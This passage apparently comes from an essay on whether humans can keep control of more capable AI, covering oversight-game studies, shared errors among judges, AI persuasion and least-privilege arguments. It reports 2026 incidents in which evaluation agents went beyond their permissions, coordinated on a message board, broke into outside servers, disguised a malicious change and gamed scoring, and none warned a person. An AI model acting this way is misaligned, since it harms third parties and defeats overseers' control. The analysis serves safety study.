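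Mead (2018) tested more directly whether power changes people, by asking whether it makes them more narcissistic. According to *It's official*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, all the participants heard that they had the best leadership score, but only half heard that they would be the "boss" of a group task and control the rewards. The others expected to have equal control. Power increased the exploitative, entitled part of narcissism among people with high testosterone. However, the experiment measured corruption with a questionnaire about willingness to misuse power, and people who say they would misuse power may not do so.

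Katherine DeCelles and three colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). They measured students' moral identity, which is how important traits such as being caring and fair are to a person's self-image. Some students then wrote about a time when they had power, and others about an ordinary day. Afterwards, each student could take up to 10 points from a shared pool of 500. More points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win.

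Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points regardless of their moral identity. Among students who had written about having power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. Power seems to have magnified a difference between people that did not appear without it. If so, giving someone power is dangerous mainly when their values are bad, and it might even make good people behave better. Developers would have good reason to work on an AI system's values before its power grows, though ordinary tests might not show whether they had succeeded.

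These two results are hard to reconcile, since moral identity helped in DeCelles's study but honesty gave no lasting protection in Bendahan's. The leaders in Bendahan's experiment had real control over other people's money, and some held it over many decisions. DeCelles's students only remembered having power and then made a single choice. Bendahan's leaders seem the closer comparison for somebody who will hold power for years.

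Results that depend on feeling powerful also call for caution. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who had recalled having power became worse at taking others' point of view. When asked to draw an E on their foreheads, they more often drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to others. Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated the test in *Many Labs 3* (2016), with students at twenty universities and an online group, and found essentially no effect.

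Another well-known claim, from a 2010 study of 42 people, was that standing in an expansive "power pose" raises testosterone and makes people take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the study in 2015 with 200 people, who felt more powerful but showed no change in hormones or behaviour. Dana Carney, the original study's first author, said in 2016 that she no longer believed the effect was real.

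These failures don't refute DeCelles's finding, because her experiment measured something else. But she used the same kind of writing exercise as Galinsky, and her finding depends on a difference between subgroups, which is particularly easy to find by chance. The failures affect Bendahan's main result less, because the leaders in that experiment didn't have to imagine their power. The findings about testosterone are more doubtful, since they too depend on differences between subgroups in fairly small samples.

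### The Stanford prison experiment

The Stanford prison experiment is the most famous experiment on power and one of the weakest. In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo built a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and randomly assigned young men to be guards or prisoners. Several guards humiliated the prisoners, woke them at night and punished them with push-ups. Zimbardo had planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped it after six days. He and many textbooks presented it as proof that ordinary people who get power over others become cruel without being told to.

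Thibault Le Texier went through the archives and interviewed participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the experimenters had given the guards rules, a daily schedule and advice on how to make the prisoners feel powerless. Much of this came from a mock prison that a student, David Jaffe, had run in a dormitory a few months earlier. Jaffe served as warden in Zimbardo's prison, and in one recording he presses a reluctant guard to be tougher. The guards thought they were helping with the experiment and did not realise that Zimbardo was studying them. In his defence, Zimbardo argued that the guards went further than their instructions.

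Even if he is right about that, nobody can tell how the guards would have behaved without the instructions, because there was no group of guards who didn't get them. If the guards were mostly trying to please Zimbardo, the experiment is about obedience, and Zimbardo was the person with the power. The experiment also had only one prison, in which a few unusually cruel guards could influence how everyone behaved.

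The volunteers in the Stanford experiment may not have been ordinary either. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two versions of a newspaper advertisement, only one of which mentioned prison life. The people who answered the prison version scored higher on aggression and authoritarianism and lower on empathy than those who answered the other. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a televised mock prison in Britain in 2001 without training the guards to be harsh. The guards never became a united group, and the prisoners overthrew them. This was also only one mock prison, with cameras everywhere, so it can't establish the opposite conclusion. The Stanford experiment should not be used as evidence about whether power corrupts.

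### How far the results carry

The power gaps in the sound experiments are tiny compared with the ones that worry Bengio. A strong player in Bone's game could do four times as much damage per unit spent as a weak one. No player could take another's endowment, prevent others from punishing, or change the rules. The experimenter handed out new money each round and paid everyone what they had earned, much as Hobbes's sovereign or Hart's courts would. The results suggest that people manage fairly well when inequality is modest and a reliable authority is in charge, but they don't show what a party strong enough to overrule that authority would do.

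The stakes are small too. Nikiforakis and Normann paid participants an average of £11.10 for about fifty minutes, and Bone and colleagues paid £16.69 for ninety. Someone who shares £10 in an experiment might still seize a country given the chance, and someone who cheats in a harmless game might behave decently in office. A 2019 review by Andrea Larney and colleagues combined many studies of people dividing money and found that larger sums made people only slightly less generous, but even the largest sums were trivial compared with what a coup offers. An hour is also too short for participants to gather loyal followers or start believing flatterers.

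Whether punishment is a credible threat depends on people's motives. In the last round of the public goods game, punishing someone can't improve their later behaviour, so a player who cares only about money won't do it. If all the players are like this and know it about one another, nobody fears punishment in the last round, so nobody contributes. The same reasoning then applies to the ninth round, and so on back to the first. Standard theory therefore predicts that such players will contribute nothing, however effective punishment is. But 19 of the 96 people who could punish did so in the last round, at their own expense, presumably because they were angry or thought it was fair.

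People may carry out a threat even when doing so no longer benefits them, and this habit could help them control an AI system. A system that predicts this has a reason to behave, whether or not it can feel anger itself, as long as it cares about what the penalty would take away and people remain strong enough to impose it. In a group of AI systems, however, the members might not punish one another as students do. They might ignore a free rider because punishing it would leave them worse off, or they might be better than people at committing themselves to punishment.

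Some results of the corruption experiments are more likely than others to apply to AI systems. An AI system has no testosterone, so results that depend on it are weak evidence of how the system would respond to power. Effects of opportunity could apply more widely, since any agent that wants money will tend to take more when more is available and nobody can object. Language models also learn from human writing, so they might copy human reactions to power. Researchers can test this by putting models in charge of something and observing what they do.

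## Tests of strong AI systems under weaker overseers

An overseer is a person or AI system that checks another system's work, and the capability gap is the difference in general ability between the two. Researchers can measure how a larger gap affects oversight by assigning weak AI models to supervise strong ones. If they tell every supervised model to defeat its overseer, the goal stays the same and only ability varies, which is roughly what is required to test Bengio's second premise.

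Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ran such tests as games in which one player tries to get away with something and the overseer tries to stop it. They used fourteen language models, nearly all of which played both roles in every game. From the results they gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

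1 / (1 + 10^*d*), where *d* = (*H* − *G*) / 400.

If models of equal general ability are equally skilled as overseer and opponent, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, an overseer wins 50 per cent of the time against an opponent of equal ability, 24 per cent against one 200 points ahead, and 9 per cent against one 400 points ahead. The overseer's win rate falls gradually as the gap grows, and even a small gap lowers it.

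Engels and colleagues measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The weakest model was rated 1103 and the strongest, a version of ChatGPT, was rated 1377. Under the rating formula, this 274-point gap implies that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 83 per cent of the time.

### From general ability to skill at a task

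Greater general ability doesn't always make a model better at a particular task. Engels and colleagues expected the relation to have three phases. Below some minimum level of general ability, a model does very badly at the task, and a slight increase in ability doesn't help. Above that minimum, skill rises steadily with general ability, then levels off once the model does the task as well as anyone can.

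They checked this by asking models to write programs that played a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. The programs' results roughly followed the three phases and levelled off once the models had found the strategy, though weaker models fitted the pattern less well.

The last phase matters for control. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is far more able at everything else. If some way of overseeing AI systems had a similar ceiling, an overseer that reached it could handle a system of any ability. Such a ceiling differs from the threshold that Hobbes, Hume and Hart suggest, beyond which a gap in power starts to matter a great deal, because a gap would stop mattering once both sides reached it.

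Two of the games show how much the task can affect the result. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers, who act as the overseers, try to work out which player is secretly a killer. The killer eliminates someone each night, and each day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote to eliminate a suspect. More able models did better in both roles, but ability helped the villagers more than it helped the killer.

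In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. The overseer acts as judge and has to pick the right answer without seeing the source material. Engels and colleagues found that on three of their four sets of questions, more able judges did better, while debaters' ratings stayed about the same regardless of their ability. On the fourth set, ability made little difference to either side. If debaters gain nothing from being more able, making them stronger doesn't reduce the judge's chances of being right, even though it widens the gap. One reason may be that a strong model always argues for the right answer as well as for the wrong one.

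Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system were 400 points ahead of the first overseer. They got 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia and about 10 per cent for each of two other games. The Debate figure is hardly better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing. All four figures come from lines fitted to the results, and no two tested models were 400 points apart. The estimates also assume that skill never levels off.

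### Overseeing in steps

The estimates allow for oversight in several steps. A trusted weak system first oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that works, the stronger system becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Whether this helps depends on which side the task favours. Suppose the overseer has a 300-point head start: when both sides have equal general ability, it is 300 points better at its role than the opponent is at the opposing role. This might happen if a deception is hard to construct but easy to spot. The table shows the overseer's chance of success with and without the head start, still assuming that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role.

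| Gap in general ability | Even roles, one step | Even roles, two steps | Head start, one step | Head start, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 13% | 64% | 58% |
| 400 | 9% | 5.8% | 36% | 41% |
| 800 | 1% | 0.8% | 5% | 13% |

At a gap of 400 points, the head start raises the chance of success in a single step from 9 to 36 per cent. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points, with the head start at each, gives a 64 per cent chance per step and 41 per cent overall. Without the head start, the chance per step is only 24 per cent, and the overall chance is under 6 per cent. Even with the head start, adding a third step would lower the overall chance from 41 to 38 per cent.

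An overseer's chances at the same capability gap can therefore differ greatly depending on how the task is structured. But the figures in every column fall as the gap grows, and extra steps only slow the fall. This supports the gradual form of Bengio's second premise for tasks at which more capable systems keep getting better at evading oversight.

The stepwise method also assumes that a system becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won, but in the games, winning only means catching one attempt at deception or judging one debate correctly. A real chain of overseers would need a way to give the stronger system the right goals, or at least be confident it has them, before putting it in charge of the next system.

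Control also has to last. If each round of oversight has a probability *p* of failing permanently, the chance of still being in control after *k* rounds is (1 − *p*) to the power of *k*. With one round a year and a 1 per cent chance of failure, people have an even chance of keeping control for about 69 years. With a 10 per cent chance of failure, this falls to less than 7 years. By this standard, even 41 per cent success would be far too low. However, many real failures can be corrected, and an overseer who misses something today may notice it next week.

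### What the games leave out

The opponents in the games tried to deceive or evade the overseer because Engels and colleagues told them to. A system with a goal of its own might try harder, or might wait for a better moment. They acknowledge that training models to behave this way would be more realistic, but they could not train the many models whose developers keep them private. They also treated the steps in a chain as independent, although a mistake at one step could make mistakes at later steps more or less likely.

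Real overseers have more possible responses than the players did, including limiting a system's access and switching it off, so they are better placed to meet Ashby's law of requisite variety. The games mostly measure capability and leave out the power people grant a system.

But the games are also easier than real oversight, because the villagers know that one player is a killer and the judge knows that one debater is wrong. Someone who checks an AI system's work usually doesn't know whether there is anything to find. If problems are rare, the overseer may stop looking carefully or raise so many false alarms that people ignore the alarms.

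None of the overseers were human, and Engels and colleagues ran most of the games between February and April 2025, with models that are now far from the strongest. The results are better evidence about how oversight changes with the capability gap between overseer and system than about anyone's chance of controlling a current system.

### Judges and the models they check

*FormalJudge* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models of different sizes acted as judges, trying to detect deception by AI agents. The judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, and small judges did worse than large ones. When the judges used formal verification, which tests explicit conditions by logic, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent for agents of every size tested. Even a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did well against agents with 72 billion.

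In a formal check, an AI system's eloquence can't affect whether a proof is valid. People still have to state the conditions to check, however, and Bengio's first premise is that they can't specify everything they want. Formal checks therefore seem most promising for the parts of a task that people can describe exactly, such as whether a file exists or a payment stayed within its limit.

A checker may not need to be stronger than the model it checks if the two are different enough. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a checker of the same size as the model but from another model family spotted wrong answers as well as a much stronger checker did. On open-ended trivia questions, a stronger checker did better, presumably because it could answer more of them correctly. The wrong answers were ordinary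 mistakes, not attempts to deceive. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models to satisfy AI judges. How many wrong answers a judge came to accept depended on the judge's own quality, with no clear effect of the gap between judge and model, but nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged.

### Errors that overseers share

An overseer can't correct a mistake that it would make itself. Suppose that two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81 per cent of the questions and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so their results match 82 per cent of the time. If the results instead match 91 per cent of the time, a simple measure of how similar their mistakes are is

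(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

On this measure, 0 means that the models' results match no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always match. At 0.5, the two models are wrong together on 5.5 per cent of the questions. The overseer therefore gets wrong 55 per cent of the questions that the other model gets wrong, compared with 10 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated. This makes the overseer much less useful, even though both models are as accurate as before.

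Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take account of the models' confidence. They then had nine AI judges mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for those models' accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent against 41).

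Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, replacing a weak overseer with a strong one will narrow the capability gap but may also make the overseer more likely to share the mistakes of the model it checks.

Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models became 7.4 percentage points more accurate on average and ended up better than their supervisors. They gained more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes, which suggests that a weaker supervisor can provide information that a stronger model lacks. However, the supervisors were weaker only in size. They had already been trained on each task and started out about 4 points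 more accurate than the larger models.

These results are correlations, and most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. Goel and colleagues point out that to show cause and effect, researchers would have to make a model less similar to others without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The tests also gave the models no incentive to deceive anyone. A model trying to mislead its overseer could perhaps do so more easily if it could detect that the overseer had the same blind spots.

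### Persuading human overseers

The system may be able to persuade a human overseer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In most of the conversations, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to.

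The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and the AI models moved it a further 4.6 points. Most of the debaters returned for two four-hour practice sessions against the AI that had beaten them, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive.

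The AI models' advantage seems to have come from writing more, and faster, than the debaters. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write at about the same length and speed as the debaters, the models did no better than the debaters who had practised against AI. This limit removed their whole advantage without making them less capable. An organisation could impose the same limit on an AI system that reports to human overseers, though the overseers would also get less information from it.

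Conversations with more factual claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People were also very bad at telling when their partner had made things up. This is a serious problem for an overseer who judges a system by how honest it sounds, and a good reason to check its claims against other sources.

The persuasion also affected how much people donated. In the last experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after their conversation. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional canvassers raised an average of 6.6 pence more per person, and an AI model raised 21.3 pence more.

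When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again months later, the AI models' effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. This fading may not help an overseer much, because a system might need to persuade them only once, when they are deciding whether to approve a change or switch the system off.

Hackenburg and colleagues name the persuasion of human auditors as a risk but did not test it. Auditors can take their time, consult colleagues and examine evidence, and their job is to be suspicious. The AI models' lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0), so expertise may give some protection. But auditors may also have to judge work beyond their expertise, and then they could have to rely mostly on the system's own explanation.

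### Whether newer systems are easier to control

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which Bengio himself chaired, found it unclear whether later AI systems would become more or less controllable. If a wider gap always made control harder, each new generation should be harder to control than the last, unless its overseers also improved. The report cited some evidence against this, since some of the more capable recent systems had been easier to control, thanks to better tools for training and oversight, and were less likely to behave incoherently in unfamiliar situations. But it also cited evidence that more capable systems find more ways to satisfy their objectives without doing what people want.

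This evidence is consistent with the results of the games. Developers usually change a system's capability and its training at the same time, so comparing generations doesn't isolate the effect of capability. In the Elo formula, better tools give the overseer a larger head start. Suppose an overseer begins with a 50 per cent chance of success and each generation of systems is 200 points more capable than the last. If better tools add 250 points to the head start each time, the overseer's chance rises to 57 per cent after one generation and 64 per cent after two. If they add only 150 points, it falls to 43 per cent and then 36 per cent.

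"Easier to control" can mean that a system follows instructions more reliably in ordinary use, which its developers may have achieved by bringing its goals closer to theirs. The games instead show what an overseer could do if that work had failed, because the goals are opposed from the start. Good behaviour in ordinary use can also mislead. In the experiment from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human feedback made AI systems more convincing but no more accurate.

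The interim review covered systems that are now more than two years old. Experts broadly agreed at the time that existing systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, because their capabilities were too limited. The ease of controlling them is therefore weak evidence that humans could control systems able to seriously resist.

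## Permissions, incidents and rival systems in deployed AI

Even a system that could outwit its overseers can do only limited harm if people tightly restrict what it can access and do. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, relies heavily on this point. They argue that AI is a tool whose effects will spread slowly, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

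### Whether people can withhold power

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on a system's power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They think a system doesn't gain power just by becoming more capable, because someone also has to connect it to something it can act on. They expect organisations such as banks and hospitals to let a system make important decisions only after it has worked reliably on less important ones. They also argue that companies have a commercial reason to keep their systems under control, since a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. In slides on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a technology from its spread and points to a large gap between AI models and useful products.

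Narayanan and Kapoor also think people have many ways to control a system without giving it perfect goals or approving everything it does. People can audit it, monitor it, install automatic cut-offs, and give it only the access its task requires, a security rule called least privilege. People also become more powerful by using AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor would compare an AI system with people who have AI tools.

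If they are right, the argument's fifth premise could fail even if AI systems become extremely capable.

The main reply is that competition rewards companies and governments for giving AI systems access. A company that lets an AI system act without approval can work faster than one that checks every step, and outsiders bear much of the risk. The Pentagon has asked for Anthropic's most advanced model for "all lawful purposes", and many people already let AI systems answer their emails. Reliability is also a poor safeguard against rare disasters, because a system that does something terrible once in a million uses might still sell very well, unlike one that makes a mistake every day.

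Critics also doubt that people with AI tools will always keep up with AI systems. For years after computers beat the best chess players, a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone. By about 2013, the person no longer added anything. Chess is a narrow game with fixed rules, so the same may not happen in running a company. But if it did, keeping a person in charge would make the company slower and worse, and competition would push companies to give up human control.

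A second reply is that a capable system might take more access than people give it, by using the access it has in ways nobody foresaw. This was mostly speculation until the summer of 2026, when two leading AI companies disclosed that it had happened.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task with software tools. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that the agents worked in isolated environments with no direct connection to the internet. They could install software through an internal service. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous hacking, to measure everything the models could do.

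OpenAI let outside researchers examine what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the six days they spent at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning.

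Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the required way, so they looked for ways to cheat. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets have this problem. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found they could leave one another messages through the installation service. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

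About 700 of the agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They mostly hoped to learn how OpenAI's scoring program worked. They had already worked out the answers to their tasks but believed the program would check how they had got them. It didn't, so they could have passed by submitting the answers. By 13 July, agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

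The two reports together give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the installation service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI replaced it, fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its tests |
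| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems | After an alert, OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to the attack |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

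Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI recognised its part eight weeks after one of its teams first saw agents using a message board.

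According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own report shows that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI had the authority and the technical means to stop the tests on 27 June. Staff who responded to the alert had linked it to ExploitGym and to agents leaving one another messages, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand how much the messages mattered.

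Luck may also have helped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that seem to have done most to coordinate the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that something outside the agents probably shut them down, but nobody has explained what. Hugging Face therefore locked out a much weaker group than the one that had broken in. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their access no longer worked. One planned to wait until the service recovered, and another posted on the message board that the route was closed.

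### Anthropic's incidents and the pauses

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, a Claude model reached the internet during a hacking test and then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI models breached three real companies during cybersecurity tests* (Tolomia, 2026). The models therefore did not have to defeat a barrier to get internet access, because people had unintentionally given it to them.

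Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, which makes about one incident for every 47,000 runs. A company can run an AI system so many times that even misbehaviour this rare becomes likely, although a person who misbehaved as rarely would seem very trustworthy. The incidents took place between April and July, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. If so, Anthropic did not notice the earliest one for about three months.

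Both companies then halted some work to regain control. According to the OECD entry, Anthropic temporarily stopped training and strengthened its security. OpenAI shut down the main model's whole family and locked away the files needed to run it. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training. The Press Trust of India reported another pause in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

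These decisions count against the strongest version of the reply about competition. OpenAI held back a product it wanted to sell, even though it had rivals. But both companies acted only after their systems had broken into other organisations, and most of the pauses were temporary. The decisions show that developers can withdraw access after an alarming incident, but they are weaker evidence about whether developers will withhold it before one happens.

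### Exceeding permission without being stronger

Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the worst incident happened with important protections switched off. OpenAI describes the models in its public summary as "operating under reduced safeguards", and argues in its technical report that the protections on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues think the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this. The measures that ended the incidents were also ordinary, such as cancelling passwords, closing accounts and turning off programs, and did not require solving the problem of giving an AI system the right goals.

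OpenAI, on the other hand, had tried to limit the agents' access to installing software and little else, but within a few days they had reached another company's servers. Least privilege works only if people know what a permission allows in practice. More capable systems are likely to find more uses for the same permission, so a limit that was safe for last year's model may not be safe for this year's. In both companies' cases, the systems got their access mainly through human error and software flaws, and competition had little to do with it.

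The agents therefore had more power than anyone had granted them, but they were still much weaker than the institutions that stopped them. OpenAI owned the computers they ran on and shut the model down within days of deciding to. Hugging Face could block their access. Neither company had to bargain with the agents or fear retaliation. In these cases, people temporarily lost control of a system because they weren't paying attention or had misunderstood its access, not because it was too strong.

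But a system could move from one situation to the other. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the installation service. Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily remove the power it has gained, because other agents may be able to take it over. If agents had copied themselves to computers that OpenAI did not own, shutting them down could have been much harder.

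The case also gives some support to the second premise, that the same flaw does more harm in a stronger agent. In May, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. In July, agents facing much the same problem broke into a company. In both cases, agents were determined to finish a task by means nobody had approved, but by July they were better organised and had found much more access. However, OpenAI reports that the agents from its main research model were trained while the first message board and unintended internet access existed. They may have learned to look for both, so the greater harm may reflect changed habits as well as greater power.

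### AI systems as checks on one another

If people can't keep up with AI systems, perhaps other AI systems can. Rough equality helps people restrain one another, and a group of AI systems could be roughly equal too. A system that tried to seize power would then face rivals that understood its methods and worked at the same speed. Even if those rivals didn't care about people, they might oppose it simply because they were competing for the same resources.

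People already use AI systems in this way on a small scale. Wijk and colleagues could not have read millions of words of agents' records in six days, so they had AI agents read them, using about $400,000 worth of computing. OpenAI has used its own models to search for weaknesses in its defences. Narayanan and Kapoor favour widespread defences because, if a few organisations hold all the best technology, a failure in one can endanger everybody.

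The July attack gives rare evidence, though not from a designed experiment, of how a large group of similar AI systems treats its own offenders. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board (58 per cent) joined the attack, but some of the 1,200 had stopped running before it began. Of 533 agents that were active at the relevant time, more than 90 per cent took part, some perhaps only briefly.

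The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them knew the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found an agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another avoided actions that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines but kept investigating them. A third asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when one of them vetoed the email as manipulative.

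No agent tried to warn a person. A search of all the records found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others could see no way to do it. Some reported problems to the message board, where they were telling the same agents that were causing the problems.

Boehm's foragers could restrain a bully because enough of them joined against him. On the message board, hardly any agents opposed the attack. The agents did enforce some rules, such as orders to wait before changing shared files, and they developed a way to sign messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another. But these rules mostly protected the group's projects. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents leaving the work to others. In the public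 goods experiments, people needed the threat of fines to cooperate this well.

The agents also coordinated much more easily than soldiers planning a coup do. More than 50 joined the message board within three hours of the first message. When one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others joined the attack within hours.

The AI systems that helped with the investigation were also imperfect checkers. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often accepted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine one, and the first checker did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second checker suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.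 Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the checkers lied to them but could not rule it out.

### Why copies are a poor test of rivals

About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of one model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. They had similar tasks and faced the same imagined obstacle. One agent's success did not make another's less likely, so they had nothing to compete for. An economist would not expect rivalry in these conditions, even among people. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that joined in are slightly better evidence, but OpenAI had trained both models.

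OpenAI had not asked any of these agents to watch the others, either. An agent told to report misconduct may behave differently from one that happens to see it. To test whether AI systems can check one another, researchers would have to use models from several developers, give them conflicting goals, tell some of them to look for misconduct and provide a reliable way to reach a person. They could then vary each condition to find out which ones matter.

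The July attack therefore can't show that independent systems would fail to restrain one another, but it does count against the idea that systems restrain one another whenever they are about equally strong. The agents were about equally strong, and that made none of them safer for Hugging Face. A thousand copies of a model run by one company will probably behave more like a single party than like a thousand independent ones, at least when they can communicate and have the same goal.

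Systems from different developers can still be alike. The work on AI judges found that models from different companies tend to make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Developers also train on much of the same text and copy one another's successful methods. Rival systems could make a deal at people's expense, as competing firms sometimes do when they fix prices. More capable systems may be better at keeping such a deal secret.

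### One controller or many

Even independent systems might fail to stop one another if attack is easier than defence. Bengio wants to prevent any single person, company or government from abusing very advanced AI, but he doubts that good systems would reliably defeat bad ones of similar strength. A defender may have to protect every weak point, since an attacker needs only one. The attacker can also choose when to strike, and some attacks do their harm before anyone can respond. For example, a new virus could spread around the world while people were still developing a vaccine.

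Suppose each person or group in control of an extremely powerful system has a 1 per cent chance of attempting something catastrophic. If there is only one controller and nobody can stop it, the risk is 1 per cent. If there are ten independent controllers, the others have to stop 90 per cent of attempts to keep the overall risk at 1 per cent. If there are 1,000, about ten will try, and the others have to stop 99.9 per cent of attempts. If they stop only 99 per cent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is nearly 10 per cent.

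Some people argue that it would be safer for one person or a small group to control superintelligent AI than to distribute it widely, as long as the AI obeyed them. Weapons have usually given each owner limited power, but a system that can improve itself or invent new weapons might give its owner nearly unlimited power. Preventing every owner from misusing it could require constant surveillance of everyone, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that distribution was supposed to avoid.

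Defenders of concentrated control also think that past tyrants are a misleading guide. Rulers have often been cruel because they feared rivals, needed their subjects' labour or believed what frightened officials told them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligent system would have nothing to fear, could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and could get an honest answer to any question. Most people care at least a little about others, so on this view a secure ruler would probably become kinder over time. The defenders accept that a sadistic ruler would still be a catastrophe.

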